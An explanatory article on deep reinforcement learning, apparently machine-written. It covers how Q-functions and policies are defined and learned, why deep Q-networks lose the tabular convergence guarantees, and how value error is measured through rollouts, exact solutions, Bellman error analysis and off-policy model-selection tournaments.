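# Why learned Q-functions and policies in deep reinforcement learning depart from the specified reward

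## The optimal Q-function a reward defines, and how networks learn it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned.

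The designer of such an agent writes a reward function, but training produces a network whose values and choices may not match what that reward implies. The agent may assign a high value to a move that always ends badly, or settle for a small reward near the start because it never found the large one further on. Telling these faults apart requires a fixed standard for the correct values, which reinforcement learning theory provides.

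### What the reward defines

The theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ afterwards. The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Real observations often contain less than this. A single frame of an Atari game does not show which way the ball is moving, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the deep Q-network, gave the network the last four frames together.

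The specified reward is the function $r$ that the designer wrote down and on which the agent trains. The return is the sum of future rewards, each later one multiplied by a further factor of the discount:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight in the return once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting also limits the magnitude of the return to at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest magnitude a single reward can have.

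A policy $\pi$ is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Its Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and the best action at every later step.

A toy environment with three states illustrates the difference. In the start state, the agent can choose "near", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or "far", which gives 0 and leads to the first of two corridor states. In each corridor state, it can choose "quit", which gives 0 and ends the episode, or "on". Choosing "on" in the first corridor state gives 0 and leads to the second, where choosing "on" again gives 2 and ends the episode. Let $\gamma = 0.9$.

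| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Value if later actions are coin flips | Optimal value $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | near | 1 | end | 1 | 1 |
| Start | far | 0 | first corridor state | 0.405 | 1.62 |
| First corridor state | on | 0 | second corridor state | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| First corridor state | quit | 0 | end | 0 | 0 |
| Second corridor state | on | 2 | end | 2 | 2 |
| Second corridor state | quit | 0 | end | 0 | 0 |

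The optimal values are calculated backwards from the last move. The last "on" is worth its reward, 2. The first "on" leads to that reward one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and "far" is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. For an agent that chooses its moves in the corridor by coin flip, "far" is worth only 0.405. The two value columns therefore rank the options for the first move in opposite order, although the reward is the same in both.

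A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. If the estimates equal $Q^*$, this policy is optimal, a standard result proved in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026). So in the corridor the optimal policy is "far", "on", "on".

The optimal choice also depends on the discount factor. "Far" is worth $2\gamma^2$, which drops below 1 once $\gamma$ is under about 0.71, and then "near" is optimal. The discount factor is therefore part of the specification, even if the designer didn't think of it that way, and so is any rescaling of the reward. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 during training, so that they could use one learning rate for games with very different scores. They conceded that this could hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell large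 rewards from small ones. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, clipping would cut the final payoff from 2 to 1 and the value of "far" to 0.81, below the value of 1 for "near". An agent that then took "near" would have learned its specified reward perfectly, and better learning could not remove the mismatch between that reward and the original payoffs.

### Why there is exactly one $Q^*$

Working backwards is easy when every episode soon ends. In an environment with loops there is no last step to begin from, and the general tool is the Bellman optimality equation:

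$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big[ \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \Big]\, P(s'|s,a).$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An equation with $Q^*$ on both sides could have no solution or several, but this one has exactly one.

Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the operation of taking any table of estimates $Q$ and replacing each entry by the right-hand side of the equation. Apply $\mathcal{T}$ to two different tables, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let $D$ be the largest gap between them at any state and action. The reward terms are identical, so they cancel. What remains at each entry is $\gamma$ times an average, over next states, of the difference between two maxima. If no entry of $Q_1$ differs from its counterpart in $Q_2$ by more than $D$, then the largest entry of $Q_1$ in a state cannot differ from the largest entry of $Q_2$ there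 by more than $D$ either, and averaging does not enlarge a gap. Hence

$$\max_{s,a} |\mathcal{T}Q_1 - \mathcal{T}Q_2| \le \gamma \max_{s,a} |Q_1 - Q_2|.$$

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. Applying $\mathcal{T}$ leaves any solution of the Bellman equation unchanged, so the gap $D$ between two solutions must satisfy $D \le \gamma D$, which forces $D = 0$. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists and that repeatedly applying $\mathcal{T}$ to any starting table converges to it. A reward, an environment and a discount factor therefore determine exactly one $Q^*$.

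There can be several optimal policies, but they all share the same $Q^*$ (Zhang, 2025, *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*). For example, if "near" gave a reward of exactly 1.62, both first moves would be optimal, so two optimal agents could act differently.

Applying $\mathcal{T}$ repeatedly is an algorithm called value iteration. In the corridor, if all estimates start at zero, the largest error is 2, at the final "on". The first sweep corrects that entry and leaves a largest error of 1.8, at the first "on". The second leaves 1.62, at "far", and the third leaves none. Each of the first two sweeps multiplies the largest error by exactly 0.9, and the third removes it entirely only because no episode lasts longer than three steps. In general, the error after $k$ sweeps is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*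 (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) translates this rate into a number of sweeps that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, the "effective horizon". Far-sighted agents therefore have a harder learning problem even without a neural network. The bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error after 44 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only after 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Learning the values in a table

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. An agent usually lacks them and has only its own experience: it was in state $s$, took action $a$, received $r$, and arrived in $s'$. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins proposed in 1989, uses each such transition to nudge one entry of the table:

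$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Updating towards a target that contains one of the agent's own estimates is called bootstrapping. The target does not depend on how the agent chose $a$, and its maximum corresponds to the greedy policy even if the agent was acting at random. Q-learning can therefore use off-policy data, meaning experience gathered by a policy other than the one whose values the agent is learning.

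Bootstrapping spreads information about reward slowly. Suppose all entries start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the agent walks the full corridor three times. After the first walk, only the entry for the final "on" has changed, to 1. After the second, the final "on" is at 1.5 and the first "on" is at 0.45. Only after the third does the entry for "far" change, to about 0.20. A single try of "near" raises its entry to 0.5. If the agent then became greedy, it would take "near" in every later episode, and its estimate for "far" would never change again.

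The lecture notes *Q-Learning* give conditions under which tabular Q-learning, with finite sets of states and actions, converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1. The agent must visit every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes for each pair must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance from a bad starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements.

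Watkins sketched the proof in 1989 and gave it in full with Peter Dayan in 1992, and *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) traces the generalisations that followed. Such proofs are easy to get wrong, and Zhang lists peer-reviewed convergence results in the field that later turned out to be wrong or incomplete. He also wrote a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, which makes the tabular guarantee very secure. His proof assumes that the agent explores with a fixed policy under which every state-action pair remains reachable from every other, and that the step sizes are $1/(t+2)^\nu$ with $\nu$ between 2/3 and 1. The limits on $\nu$ come from the proof technique.

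The theorem's guarantee applies only in the limit, though. Agents commonly explore with an $\epsilon$-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy one otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an agent whose current estimates favour "near" and "quit" picks each of the three moves it needs with probability 0.05, so it completes the corridor once in 8,000 episodes on average. The theorem still holds for this agent, but the agent may well never reach the reward of 2 in a training run of 5,000 episodes.

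### One update of a deep Q-network

A table has an entry for every pair of state and action, which is infeasible when the state is a screen of pixels. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters $\theta$. In a deep Q-network (DQN), the formula is a neural network $Q_\theta$ that takes the state as input and outputs a value for each action, so a single pass gives all the values needed to choose the greedy action.

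Training alternates between acting and updating. The agent acts $\epsilon$-greedily and stores each transition, with a flag for whether the episode ended, in a replay buffer. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames. For an update, the algorithm draws a small random batch from the buffer (32 transitions in their case) and computes a target for each:

$$y = r \ \text{ if the episode ended}, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

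It then takes a gradient step on $\theta$ to reduce the squared loss, the average of $(y - Q_\theta(s,a))^2$ over the batch.

The barred parameters $\bar\theta$ belong to the target network, a copy of the Q-network whose weights change only occasionally. The 2013 algorithm computed its targets from the current weights. The 2015 version, which Mnih's group tested on 49 Atari games, introduced the target network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the target network keeps the target from shifting at every gradient step.

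For the transition from the start through "far" into the corridor, suppose the target network gives 1.5 for "on" and 0.2 for "quit". The target is then 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. If the Q-network currently gives 1.1 for "far", the gradient step pushes that output up towards 1.35. The step treats the target as a constant because, as *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains, value should flow backwards in time, from later states to earlier ones. If a single network supplied both numbers and the gradient ran through both, the algorithm could also close the gap by lowering the corridor's value towards the start's. For a transition through "near", the target would be exactly 1, because the episode ends there. Only final transitions like this have targets based on reward alone, since every other target includes the network's own earlier estimates.

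While the target network is fixed, the targets are noisy samples whose average is $\mathcal{T}Q_{\bar\theta}$, the result of applying the Bellman operation once to the frozen copy. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) use this in *Beyond the Independence Assumption* to treat each round of training between target updates as an ordinary regression problem. A deep Q-network thus performs value iteration with an approximate fit in place of each exact sweep.

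The replay buffer helps with that fit. Consecutive frames are very similar, and random draws from a large store break up much of the similarity. Halgryn and colleagues measured the dependence left in the batches on three standard test environments and found it reduced but still present. Deep Q-learning can also work without a replay buffer or a target network. PQN, a later method that *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on, drops both and gets its stability from many parallel copies of the environment, normalised network layers and multi-step targets.

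### What the network loses

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall. Several separate parts of the argument for tabular convergence fail for neural networks.

The first property lost when a network replaces the table is the contraction. Changing one entry of a table doesn't affect the others, but a network's outputs all depend on the same weights, so the step that raised "far" may also raise "near", or "quit" in a corridor state that was not in the batch. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) analyzed how this spillover combines with bootstrapping and off-policy data, and concluded that the update is unlikely to be a contraction for commonly used networks. Errors can then grow from one update to the next, and in bad cases the estimates diverge, growing far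 beyond any possible return.

The network may also have no setting of its weights that reproduces $Q^*$ exactly. Large networks can come close. *Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks* (2025) proves a version of this, but notes that proving good weights exist doesn't provide a way to find them.

Uniqueness can fail even for much simpler approximators. When the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, the algorithm can at best solve a projected Bellman equation, in which the estimate equals the closest fit to $\mathcal{T}Q$ that the features allow. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, give a one-parameter example in which this equation can have no solution or more than one if the exploring policy ignores the current estimates. If exploration instead follows the estimates, with some added randomness, a solution exists and the parameters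 stay bounded, but one of their examples still has two solutions. The values an agent settles on can therefore satisfy the projected equation without being $Q^*$.

The condition on visits can't be met either. *Does DQN Learn?* (2022) observes that games like Atari have far too many states and actions for an agent to see each one repeatedly. In practice, coverage matters instead, meaning how fully the training data include the important states and actions.

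In 2019, the standard form of deep Q-learning had no known convergence guarantee. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a 2023 proof of one by Zhang and co-authors (not the Zhang who wrote the Lean proof). The proof assumes that the network class contains the true Q-function. It shows that the largest error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the replay buffer's size, so a hundred times more data gives a tenth of the error.

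Halgryn and colleagues avoid the usual, unrealistic assumption that the batch samples are independent. Their bound on the gap between $Q^*$ and the Q-function of the resulting policy has two parts. The first shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds, because $\mathcal{T}$ is a contraction. The second shrinks with the amount of data, but more slowly than it would for independent samples. For a target function of smoothness 2 and intrinsic dimension 4, and ignoring logarithms, halving the second part takes 64 times the data instead of 16. They assume that applying $\mathcal{T}$ to any network in the class gives a function that networks can fit well, that the data cover what the learned policies will visit, and that one unchanging policy gathered the data. They acknowledge that the last assumption is false in a normal training run, and their result for the batches does not extend to the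 usual practice of drawing them uniformly with replacement.

These theorems explain why deep Q-learning can work, but they are of limited use for certifying a particular agent. Their main assumptions concern $Q^*$ and the operation $\mathcal{T}$, which are unknown in an environment large enough to need a network, so the accuracy of a trained network's values has to be measured.

### Training the policy directly

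Policy gradient methods, the other main way to train an agent, don't use $Q^*$ as a target. They give the policy its own adjustable parameters, often the weights of a network that outputs action probabilities, and change them in the direction that raises expected return. In practice, this means making actions more likely when they led to better returns than others did. Chi and colleagues describe this as an optimiser's view of the problem, and attribute the methods' popularity to how easily they combine with neural networks and with continuous actions such as motor torques, where taking a maximum over all actions is awkward. Many algorithms also train a Q-network to evaluate the actions. However, expected return is not a concave function of the parameters, so following the gradient may not reach the maximum. The gradient also depends on the value of actions under the current policy. For an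 agent still flipping coins in the corridor, these values are in the table column where "far" is worth 0.405 and "near" is worth 1.

### Three questions to ask of a trained agent

We can ask three questions about an agent trained by either method. The first is whether its value estimates are correct, and the second is whether any errors make its policy worse. An agent that estimates 3 for "near" and 5 for "far" has both values badly wrong, but its greedy policy still makes the best first move. An agent that correctly estimates 1 for "near" but estimates 0.9 for "far" makes a smaller error than either of those, yet loses 0.62 of return in every episode. The third question is whether training could have found a better policy. An agent might take "near", choose "quit" if it ever reached the corridor, and correctly estimate the value of every action under that policy. Checking those estimates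 against the agent's own behaviour would find no errors, but it wouldn't show whether training could have found a better policy.

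## Measuring how wrong a learned Q-function is

The value error of an estimate is the estimated value minus the true one. The true value can be $Q^\pi$ for the agent's current policy or the optimal $Q^*$, and an estimate can match one but not the other. The direct checks, in order of increasing computation, compare the estimates with the largest possible return, with returns from running the policy, and with an exact solution. Most people look first at the training loss, which takes no extra computation but is a poor measure of value error.

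### The largest possible return

No return can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in magnitude, so any estimate beyond this limit is wrong. You can check this with only the reward scale and a log of the largest absolute Q-value in each batch. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, applied this check to 336 variants of deep Q-learning in each of 57 Atari games. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit was 100. In many runs the estimates exceeded it, which the researchers called soft divergence. These estimates often rose above a million and then usually fell back below 100. The log therefore has to cover the whole run, because inspecting only the final networks would have missed most of this divergence.

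The limit must use the reward that the network trains on, after any clipping or rescaling. It is very loose, because only an agent that collects the largest reward at every step could reach it. In the corridor, $r_{\max}$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the limit is 20, ten times the highest true value, and even an estimate of 15 for "near" would fall within it. Knowledge of the task can give tighter bounds. An episode in the corridor gives at most one nonzero reward, so no value there can exceed 2, and since no reward is negative, no value can be below 0.

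### Returns from rollouts

A rollout is a run of the policy in the environment. The discounted return from any step onwards is a sample of the true value of the action taken at that step, so averages of these returns can be compared with the Q-function's estimates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) made this comparison for DQN on six Atari games and found that the estimates ended up well above the returns that the trained policies achieved.

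In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) estimate a learned Q-function's error after every 250,000 steps of training. They let the agent play for 125,000 steps and keep the completed episodes. Their estimate is the average Q-value over all state-action pairs in those episodes minus the average discounted return from the same pairs.

Small mistakes can spoil this comparison. The returns must use the same discount factor and clipped rewards as training, which often makes them far smaller than the game score. If the algorithm adds a bonus for random behaviour to the value, as soft actor-critic does, the returns must include that bonus too. The policy should be almost greedy, because a deep Q-network estimates the value of its greedy policy and exploration would change the returns. Nagarajan and colleagues take a random action only once in a thousand steps. They also cut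 episodes off after 27,000 steps and complete the truncated returns with the network's own estimate for the last state. Because of discounting, this estimate has a weight below 0.005 for more than 98% of the state-action pairs in a truncated episode, so it has little effect on their returns.

The average difference can be near zero even when individual errors are large, since estimates that are 10 too high in half the states and 10 too low in the rest cancel out. Measuring the error at a single state and action requires a simulator that can restart from that point, and usually many rollouts, because individual returns are noisy. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used 2,048 rollouts for each of 256 state-action pairs, more than half a million in total. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) used fewer rollouts to test a network that estimates the value of partly written text,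 with 16 full continuations from each of 256 starting points. If the reward is 0 or 1, an average over 16 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.125, which is too imprecise to judge the estimate at one starting point. The average over all 256 is accurate to about 0.01.

Restarting the simulator also makes it possible to test actions that a nearly greedy policy hardly ever takes in ordinary episodes. The tester puts the simulator in a chosen state, forces one of these actions, and lets the policy continue from there.

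Rollouts, however, test an estimate against $Q^\pi$, not $Q^*$. Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN, a variant of DQN meant to reduce overestimation, overestimated its returns in all 57 games except Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents were unable to obtain any reward. An estimate near zero is accurate for an agent that never scores, but far below $Q^*$ in a game that has points to win.

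In principle, enough rollouts could close this gap for a greedy agent. If its estimates matched the returns for every action in every state, they would satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and so equal $Q^*$. But it is difficult to reach every state. Suppose an agent in the corridor correctly values "near" at 1, estimates 0 for everything else, and breaks ties in favour of "quit". From the start, "near" returns 1, and forcing "far" returns 0 because the agent then quits. Forcing "on" in the first corridor state also returns 0, because the agent quits one step later. All three returns match the estimates. Only a rollout that starts in the second corridor state and forces "on" would expose the error, and in a large environment nobody would know to start there.

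How closely a Q-function matches returns also doesn't measure how well the agent acts. Adding the same number to the value of every action changes every value error without changing which action the agent chooses. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) makes this point after comparing five algorithms on simulated walking and hopping robots.

### Exact solutions of small problems

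If the environment is small enough to list every state and transition, value iteration gives $Q^*$ to any desired precision. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used this to find where errors in learned Q-functions come from. They solved eight small problems exactly, including mazes and a pendulum with its positions rounded to a grid. They then trained networks with an idealised algorithm that computes the exact Bellman target at every state, and replaced the idealised parts one by one with sampled data and a replay buffer.

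For each network size, Fu and colleagues also computed the closest fit to $Q^*$ that the network could represent. If that fit is poor, the network is too small, but if it is good and training still ends far from it, the problem is in the training process. The idealised algorithm has no sampling noise, so the remaining gap comes from bootstrapping. They found that this gap was often significant for small networks, while function approximation harmed large networks much less.

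*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) introduced BRIDGE, a larger set of test problems made up of 155 popular benchmark environments for which a program listed every state. In many of them, acting greedily on the Q-function of a purely random policy is optimal. That Q-function can be far from $Q^*$, which is another reason not to judge a policy's performance by value error.

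The time needed to compute an exact solution rises steeply with the number of states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* estimates the time for one sweep of value iteration in a model of when to replace bus engines. With one engine, the model has 175 states and a sweep takes 61 microseconds. With three engines, it has 5.4 million states and a sweep takes about three days. With five, a sweep would take 27 million years. These figures assume that any state can lead to any other. If each action had only one possible outcome, the sweep for three engines would take less than a second at the same computing speed, so some fairly large deterministic games can be solved exactly.

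Solving a reduced problem exactly can reveal a bug or a badly chosen setting, but it doesn't guarantee that the network trained on the full problem is accurate. Fu and colleagues checked whether the trends from their small problems also held on four simulated robots.

### How the Bellman error hides value error

It is natural to read a low training loss as a sign of accurate values. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed how badly this can mislead. They studied the simpler task of estimating $Q^\pi$ for a fixed policy $\pi$, for which the Bellman equation has no maximum:

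$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the expected reward, $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over what may happen next. The Bellman error $\epsilon$ is the difference between the two sides when an estimate $Q$ takes the place of $Q^\pi$. Write the estimate as the true value plus the value error, $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$, and substitute it on both sides:

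$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \Delta(s,a) - r - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a') + \Delta(s',a')\big].$$

By the Bellman equation, all the terms without $\Delta$ cancel, which leaves

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

The Bellman error is thus the value error at the current state and action minus $\gamma$ times the average value error one step later. If both have the same sign, they largely cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a Q-function that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If the errors are +1 or −1 at random, the average absolute Bellman error is 1, a hundred times larger, although the values are no less accurate.

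The relation also works in the other direction. Moving the last term to the left gives $\Delta = \epsilon + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta']$, where the prime marks the next step, and applying this again and again gives

$$\Delta = \epsilon + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon''] + \dots$$

So the value error is the discounted sum of all the Bellman errors on the policy's path. Suppose the absolute Bellman error averages 1 over the states and actions that the policy visits, and the discount factor is 0.99. If every Bellman error is +1, they add up to a value error of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. But if the policy alternates between two states with value errors of about +0.5 and −0.5, the Bellman error in the first state is $0.5 - 0.99 \times (-0.5)$, or about 1, and in the second it is about −1. The value errors can't be much smaller than this on average, so an average absolute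 Bellman error of 1 can mean that the average size of the value error is anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

The exact identity fails for Q-learning because of the maximum, but a Q-function can still be far from $Q^*$ and have a small Bellman error. For example, adding a constant $c$ to $Q^*$ everywhere produces an error of only $(1-\gamma)c$ in the Bellman optimality equation.

### One missing transition

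The range from 0.5 to 100 assumes that the Bellman error is known wherever the policy goes. If it is known only on a finite dataset, the value error has no upper limit. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, one action, and a reward that is always 0, so all true values are 0. The dataset contains a single transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$. Suppose that with $\gamma = 0.99$ the network estimates 99 for $s_0$ and 100 for $s_1$. The Bellman error on the data is $99 - 0 - 0.99 \times 100 = 0$, but the estimate for $s_0$ is wrong by 99. Any other pair of estimates in the same ratio would also give a Bellman error of 0.

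The Bellman error can also be large when every value in the dataset is estimated correctly. Suppose the only value in the dataset is that of $s_0$. If the network estimates the correct value of 0 for $s_0$ but −100 for $s_1$, the Bellman error is 99.

With a recorded transition out of $s_1$, the false solution would show up as a Bellman error, because the estimate of 100 would have to agree with the reward and value estimate that follow. Without that transition, both estimates can fit the data and still be wrong. More generally, whenever the policy would reach a state-action pair missing from the dataset, infinitely many wrong Q-functions have zero Bellman error on all of the data.

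### The experiment on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues then tested whether these problems occur with ordinary networks and ordinary data, using five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They evaluated an expert policy trained for three million steps with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They ran noisy versions of this expert to gather datasets of a million transitions each. At noise level 0.5, half of the actions were chosen at random and the rest had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 added, where actions range from −1 to 1.

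The simulator and the expert are both deterministic, so the Bellman error can be computed exactly from single transitions, and a single 1,000-step rollout from a given state and action gives the true value almost exactly.

They compared three ways to train the network:

- Bellman residual minimisation reduces the squared Bellman error directly, and changes the estimates on both sides of the equation to do so.
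- Fitted Q-evaluation treats the right-hand side as a fixed target from a slowly updated copy, like a deep Q-network, but uses the given policy's next action instead of the maximum.
- Monte Carlo regression fits the network to observed returns and does not use the Bellman equation.

With on-policy data (gathered by the expert itself, without noise), direct minimisation had the lowest Bellman error and Monte Carlo regression the highest. Direct minimisation nevertheless typically had the highest value error. The gap widened with noisy data, on which they compared only the two methods based on the Bellman equation. These are the results for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner:

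| Noise in the data | Direct minimisation: Bellman error | Direct minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1219.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the expert's average true value. At noise 0.5, fitted Q-evaluation had 1,600 times the Bellman error of direct minimisation but half the value error. Within each method, the Bellman error was lower at noise 0.5 than at noise 0.1, but the value error was higher. Fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on every noisy dataset for all five robots, though the averages leave out some of its HalfCheetah runs that diverged at noise 0.1 and 0.2.

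The expert's average value on HalfCheetah is about 1,382, so the value error of 0.50 in the last row means that the estimates were off by about 691 in the original units. The typical Bellman error was the square root of 0.09, or 0.3. If it had been that small everywhere the expert goes, the value error could not have averaged more than about 30. Most of the error must therefore come from states and actions missing from the data, as in the example with two states. Direct minimisation can adjust its estimates for those missing pairs until the equation balances. Fitted Q-evaluation cannot adjust its target in this way, so it depends on the network generalising sensibly to the missing pairs.

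Cancellation can make the Bellman error misleading even when no transitions are missing from the data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained the same three methods on one complete HalfCheetah episode. Directly minimising the Bellman error gave an average absolute Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39, which is 57 times as large. Monte Carlo regression gave a higher Bellman error, 2.76, but a much lower value error, 2.75.

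### When the Bellman error is informative

Despite these results, the Bellman error can still be useful for comparing networks trained by the same method. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared only networks trained by directly minimising the Bellman error, its correlation with the value error on on-policy data was between 0.74 and 0.99 for all five robots. For networks trained by fitted Q-evaluation, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.81 for four robots but only 0.11 for the fifth, a humanoid, even after they removed the 30% of networks with the highest Bellman errors. The correlations are probably high in most cases because networks trained by the same method have similar biases, so roughly the same share of the error cancels in each.

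On data from the slightly noisy policy, the correlations for direct minimisation were all negative, between −0.46 and −0.83, while those for fitted Q-evaluation ranged from −0.90 to 0.85. The training loss of fitted Q-evaluation, which has the same form as the loss of a deep Q-network, was no better a guide to accuracy than the Bellman error. A falling loss on fresh on-policy data is therefore some evidence of progress within one training setup, but it does not show which of two algorithms has the more accurate values. On old data or data from other policies, the loss may fall while the values become less accurate.

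Randomness in the environment also distorts the measurement, a problem the MuJoCo experiment avoided. A single transition gives only a sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The difference between the Q-function's estimate and this sample is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The average squared TD error equals the average squared Bellman error plus the variance of the sampled target, and this variance depends on the Q-function being tested (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026, *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*).

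Choosing the Q-function with the lowest average squared TD error can select a wrong function over the true one. For example, an action might give no reward and lead with equal probability to a state worth 2 or a state worth 0, where the agent receives that amount as reward and the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the action is worth 0.9. The true values have squared TD errors of 0.81 on the first step and 0 on the second, which average 0.405. If the network instead estimates 1.55 and 0.45 for the two later states and still 0.9 for the action, the average is only 0.224.

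### Choosing a Q-function without a simulator

When rollouts are impossible or too risky, for instance when the data are medical records, off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy gathered. According to *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025), fitted Q-evaluation remains a common way to do this, but its usual convergence guarantee fails if the network class cannot represent the result of each Bellman update. To address this, the paper proposes giving more weight to transitions that the evaluated policy would encounter more often.

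Its results also depend on the network's size, the learning rate and other settings. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, describe a circular problem: practitioners use evaluation methods to tune their training algorithms, but have no good way to tune the evaluation methods. Their answer, LSTD-Tournament, takes a set of candidate Q-functions $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$ and gives each candidate $Q_i$ the score

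$$\max_k \left| \text{average of } Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi)\big) \right|,$$

where the average runs over transitions held back from training, and $Q_i(s',\pi)$ is the candidate's value for the policy's action in the next state. The lowest score wins. The expression in the inner brackets is the TD error. Because the formula multiplies it by another number instead of squaring it, random noise averages out and the variance term disappears. For the true $Q^\pi$, every one of these averages tends to zero.

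Liu and colleagues tested the tournament method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using 15 versions of the simulator that differed in gravity or in random noise. They treated one version as the real environment and computed a candidate Q-function from each version, using 128 rollouts per value. With 3,200 transitions for choosing among the candidates, the tournament was reliable across settings. Some other methods did better in particular cases but failed badly when a different version was treated as real. Most methods got worse as the data covered less of what the evaluated policy does.

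Van der Laan and colleagues refined the idea in October 2026. They multiply the TD error by the difference $Q_i - Q_j$ between two candidates. The ideal multiplier would be the candidate's own value error, $Q_i - Q^\pi$, because under suitable conditions the resulting average bounds the squared value error. If some competitor $Q_j$ is close to $Q^\pi$, the difference is close to this ideal. Nobody knows which competitor that is, so the method scores each candidate against every competitor, subtracts a penalty that depends on the size of the difference, and keeps the worst result. It often chose more accurately than LSTD-Tournament on Hopper and did about equally well on DeepOPE, a standard set of evaluation problems. Its guarantee needs a technical condition on how the Bellman operation behaves under the data distribution. A weighted version avoids that condition but requires an estimate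 of how much more often each state and action occurs under the policy than in the data.

When only logged data is available, this work favours training several candidates with fitted Q-evaluation and choosing among them by tournament on held-out transitions rather than by lowest loss. The tournament ranks the candidates but does not measure how wrong the winner is. The ranking can also be wrong. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) found that an observable Bellman criterion need not order candidates by their true value error. Fujimoto and colleagues' argument about missing transitions implies that any measure computed from incomplete data can fail in this way. If even a few real runs of the policy are possible, their returns provide evidence about its value that reanalysing the old data cannot.

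## Value estimates that grow beyond any possible return

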